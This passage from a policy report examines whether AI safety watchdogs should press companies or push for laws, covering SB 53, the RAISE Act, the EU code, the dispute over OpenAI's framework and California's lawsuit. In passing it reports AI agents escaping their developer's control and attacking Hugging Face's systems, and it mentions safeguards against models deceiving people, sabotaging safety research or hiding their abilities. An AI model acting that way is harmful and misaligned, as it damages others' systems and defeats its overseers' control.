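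Nobody appears to have measured whether campaigns make AI researchers more or less concerned about safety. Watchdogs can lower the risk of making them less concerned by criticising managers' decisions rather than individual researchers. They can also choose demands that staff have reason to support, such as an end to OpenAI's exit agreements.

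## Should watchdogs press companies or press for law?

A law can bind every developer at once, unlike a campaign against a single company. Developers have also dropped several demanding promises, which strengthens the case for law. But legislators in California, New York and the European Union based many of their rules on what companies already did voluntarily, and California left much of the checking to outsiders. So watchdogs that press companies also do some of the groundwork for law.

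### The case against pressing companies

A company gives in when agreeing harms it less than continuing to refuse, so campaigns mostly win changes that are easy for the company to make. The company might have made many of these changes within a year or two anyway, and the campaigners then have to start again with its competitors.

A law can make expensive changes cheaper. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million in delayed sales and another $200 million in customers lost to rivals. A campaign for the extra testing has to overcome a $250 million cost. If a law requires every developer to do the testing, most of the $200 million loss disappears, because no rival can get ahead by skipping it. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's pledge to pause failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong.

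Small groups can also influence legislation, as Encode did with California's SB 53.

A more serious charge is that voluntary measures prevent better laws. Critics who think only profit-maximising companies survive argue that a company's safety policy can persuade the public and legislators that somebody is already dealing with the problem. They also dislike turning such policies into law, because legislators then start from the companies' outline instead of from scratch, even though governments don't usually need companies' consent to regulate them.

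### When do companies regulate themselves to avoid a law?

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this problem in a 2000 paper on pollution, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising politically. If they do, they and the companies compete to influence the law. Companies can avoid this contest by cleaning up enough beforehand that consumers don't find organising worthwhile.

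A simplified version shows who gains. Let *L* be the value of a strong law to the public, *p* the chance that a campaign for it succeeds, and *c* the campaign's cost. If companies have already taken voluntary measures worth *v*, a successful campaign adds only *L* − *v*. The public will not bother to campaign if *p*(*L* − *v*) is no more than *c*, so the companies need to offer:

*v* = *L* − *c*/*p*

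Suppose the law is worth 10 to the public, a campaign has a 50% chance of success, and campaigning costs the public 2. The companies can prevent the campaign by adopting voluntary measures worth 6. A campaign would bring the public 5 on average, or 3 after its costs, so the public is better off with the voluntary measures.

The companies can gain too. Suppose each unit of safety costs them 1, and fighting the campaign would cost them 2. They would expect to lose 7 by fighting, but only 6 by acting voluntarily. Both sides gain because neither has to pay for a political fight.

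| Cost of campaigning for the law | Voluntary measures needed to prevent the campaign | What the companies do | What the public gets after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Fight, because volunteering costs more than 7 | 4 on average |
| 2 | 6 | Volunteer | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | Volunteer | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Companies offer nothing when campaigning is so expensive that they face no real threat of a law. A watchdog that gathers evidence legislators can use might lower the cost of campaigning from 4 to 2. That would triple what companies offer, even if no law passed. If campaigning becomes even cheaper, companies prefer to fight.

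The good result depends on the companies delivering what they offered. If they promise measures worth 6 and deliver 2, the public gets less than the 3 it could have expected from a campaign. The companies only need to appear to keep their promises until legislators move on. The public can also lose if the groups best able to campaign settle for measures that do little for everyone else.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for their model in American data on toxic chemicals. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers treated as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. Such states may differ in other ways that also reduce pollution, so the comparison is only suggestive.

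AI developers' promises fit the bad case fairly well. Outsiders cannot check many of them, and companies have dropped some of the most important ones. So a watchdog that praises a promise without following up could leave the public worse off than if the company had promised nothing.

#### Did voluntary commitments delay regulation?

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill on AI safety, objecting that it was too burdensome for developers, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models*. The veto came four months after the Seoul summit, which fits the theory that promises forestall laws, but his objection was not that voluntary measures were enough. He then asked experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53.

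So the promises did not prevent a law in California, though they may have made it easier for Newsom to accept a weak one. Industry lobbying explains the weakness at least as well. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against it.

The danger that voluntary commitments will forestall a law is more plausible at the federal level. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Opponents of a binding law can now point to the agreement as an alternative. But President Trump had signed an order against state AI safety laws the year before, so the agreement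 cannot be the original reason for his opposition.

### What happens after everyone has adjusted?

The Effective Altruism Forum post that warned companies may cut their own safety work when outsiders pay for it also argues that people should judge safety work by the situation after companies, governments and the public have all responded to it. This raises doubt about what watchdogs achieve, because a company that accepts one precaution under pressure may spend less on another. If it was aiming for 10 units of precaution and a campaign gets it to adopt 2 particular units, it may choose only 8 more itself, leaving the total unchanged.

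In this argument, the same reasoning applies to public awareness of risk. Accidents frighten people, so companies do more safety work and governments consider stricter rules. As the work succeeds, accidents become rarer and people pay less attention, which weakens the motive for further work. More powerful models then need more precautions to stay equally safe. On this account, the attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI's precautions had fallen behind its models' abilities.

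The author therefore prefers policy advocacy, because a law can keep precautions in place after people stop worrying. Groups with a plan ready can also make use of the next accident. The author compares this to preparing for pandemics, and thinks the world might have been better prepared after Covid-19 if well-funded groups had already been lobbying for preparedness. Companies would respond by spending more on lobbying, but this would at least cost them money, and the author doubts they could cancel all the progress.

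This implies, disturbingly, that preventing small accidents might do slight harm by removing warnings that could lead to a strong law. The author accepts that small accidents may also prompt work that prevents larger ones, and that nobody knows when AI will become capable enough to cause an unrecoverable accident. Both points are strong reasons not to rely on accidents. The people whose systems an AI agent attacks also have no reason to accept the damage for the sake of better legislation.

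This argument counts less against watchdogs, who can raise awareness of a danger before anyone gets hurt, than against campaigners who win a private concession and then tell everyone the problem is solved.

California's record suggests that accidents can prompt AI safety laws, but legislators do not always need an accident like the Hugging Face attack before they act. SB 53 passed ten months before that attack. Afterwards, Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, CBS News reports. OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), though OpenAI disputes that it opposed the bill. The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026)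 reports.

### How promises became duties

The best reply to the forestalling argument is that laws are often based on what companies already do voluntarily. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter made this point, and another reader accepted it but asked how long the next step would take, since it had taken so long to get any safety policies at all. In California, a law took effect about two and a half years after the first White House promises, and Newsom signed it less than eight months after the Seoul deadline.

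Watchdogs and researchers supplied some of the evidence in between. In June 2025, Newsom's advisers published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It found "systemic opacity" in important areas of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more public information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting accidents.

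Several of its contributors had spent years rating technology companies. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had led work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Deborah Raji, who had retested the face recognition products, was in the writing group. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener drew on these recommendations when he expanded his bill to require public disclosure, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The advisers also used lessons from consumer products, energy and the early internet, so scorecards were only one source of the law.

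The table traces the main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Duty | Earlier voluntary practice | Where it appears now |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and follow it | The Seoul commitments of 2024 | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code |
| Report on a new model's abilities and risks | Model cards and the White House promises of 2023 | SB 53 requires a public report by the time of release; under the EU code, a report goes to regulators |
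| Protect model weights | The White House promises | SB 53 makes companies describe their protection; the EU code asks for security measures |
| Report serious incidents to the government by a deadline | No close equivalent | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Little beyond companies' own policies | SB 53, for some employees |
| Let outsiders check the company's work | The White House promise to use some independent testers | Illinois's SB 315 requires audits |

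Most of the duties to publish information began as voluntary practice, but legislators had to add deadlines, penalties and legal protection for employees. The most demanding promise companies made in Seoul was not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not contain, and it has not become a general rule. SB 53 mostly lets each company decide in its own framework when it would stop.

Gallagher objects that companies still write the standards and judge whether they have met them. She reports that Dean Ball, by contrast, considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules a strength because AI changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. She thinks he is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical details, but she would not leave those details to the companies either.

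Her model is American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government decides what results it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Clark is a founder of Anthropic, so even this alternative to company-written rules comes partly from the industry.

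SB 53 also gives watchdogs a new reason to press individual companies. According to ML Strategies, a consultancy, the law requires developers to explain how they have incorporated "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If watchdogs persuade enough companies to adopt a safety test, the others may have to explain publicly how they have taken it into account.

### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

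The first public test of SB 53 was The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its "high" cybersecurity rating required. Altman said it was the company's first model to reach that rating. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Leaving them out could break the law as well as OpenAI's own promise to use them.

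OpenAI's safety report partly supported the allegation. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI said this report had clarified the framework's ambiguous wording, so that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", indirect tests that OpenAI uses because it has no definitive test. OpenAI told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

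The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since one of its earlier, less advanced models already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Calvin, Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the wording was unambiguous. All three had criticised OpenAI before, but outsiders still have good reason to be sceptical, because OpenAI published its clarification with the model, when a stricter reading would already have been inconvenient.

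Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own safety framework and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the framework and describes it honestly. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before it released the model. The law therefore gives companies a reason both to keep their frameworks accurate and to make them weak. Anthropic's framework for SB 53 is thinner than its voluntary one.

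No fine or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known as of December 2026. The attorney general's office may be investigating without saying so, or it may have decided that OpenAI's reading of its framework was defensible. Enforcement also takes expertise that the office was only beginning to acquire in late 2025, when it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025).

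#### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

California sued OpenAI in November under older laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Wiener thought narrowing the law was a mistake.

The law might not cover such an attack because of how it defines catastrophic risk. A risk counts only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). An AI agent can break into another company's computers without causing nearly that much harm.

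California nevertheless relies on the kind of argument watchdogs make. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

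The lawsuit also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalty would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer who had read a misleading statement. No court has yet ruled on the case.

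The investigation has already produced information that watchdogs could not get. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more often than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That does not mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks, and OpenAI's answer was incomplete, but it still gave the public more information about the scale of the problem than earlier outside research had.

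### Who can complain, inspect or sue?

SB 53 gives watchdogs no right to inspect a developer or sue it for breaking its framework. They can send evidence to the attorney general, who alone can seek the law's penalties. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says it is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law and has invited the public to report AI cybersecurity incidents and risks.

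Watchdogs' public reports matter because the state has no inspectors who routinely check whether companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, presents this as a flaw.

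| Rules | Who can complain | Who can inspect | Who can sue or impose fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Anyone can inform the attorney general; certain employees have protection from retaliation | No routine inspector, though the attorney general can subpoena records | The attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation; protected employees can sue over retaliation |
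| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Anyone can inform the attorney general | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers | The attorney general, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, which the code of practice supports | Businesses that build on a model can complain formally; a panel of scientists can send alerts | The European AI Office can demand documents and test models | The European Commission, for up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

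Developers choose whether to sign the European code, but the AI Act binds them either way. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for developers since August 2026, and its fines can be far larger than the American ones. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion could owe up to $1.2 billion, which equals the maximum penalty for 1,200 violations of SB 53.

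Illinois's SB 315 brings in independent auditors. When California's advisers reported in June 2025, legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills that included annual third-party audits. An auditor with access to a company's records could answer questions that a watchdog can't, such as whether Google's Deep Think ran on a new model. But an audit's usefulness depends on the rules the auditor checks against. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its legal framework would probably find it compliant, because the company wrote a framework that was easy to follow.

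Watchdogs will still need insiders, and California's SB 53 protects fewer of them than the bill's supporters wanted. Late amendments narrowed which employees it protects, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer in another department who notices a broken promise may have to rely on weaker general laws.

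SB 53 also leaves out many companies. According to Mondaq, its framework requirement applies only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would not have covered Cognition when The Midas Project began its campaign there. Watchdogs that want smaller companies to adopt safety policies still have to persuade or embarrass them.

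From January 2027, California must publish annual summaries of serious incidents and of employees' reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The state will remove names and combine the figures, so watchdogs will see roughly how often things go wrong but not which company was responsible.

The state laws may not last. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI laws but did not pass it. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state laws without creating federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. If Congress agreed, The Midas Project could still report that OpenAI had broken its framework, but California could no longer fine the company for it under SB 53.
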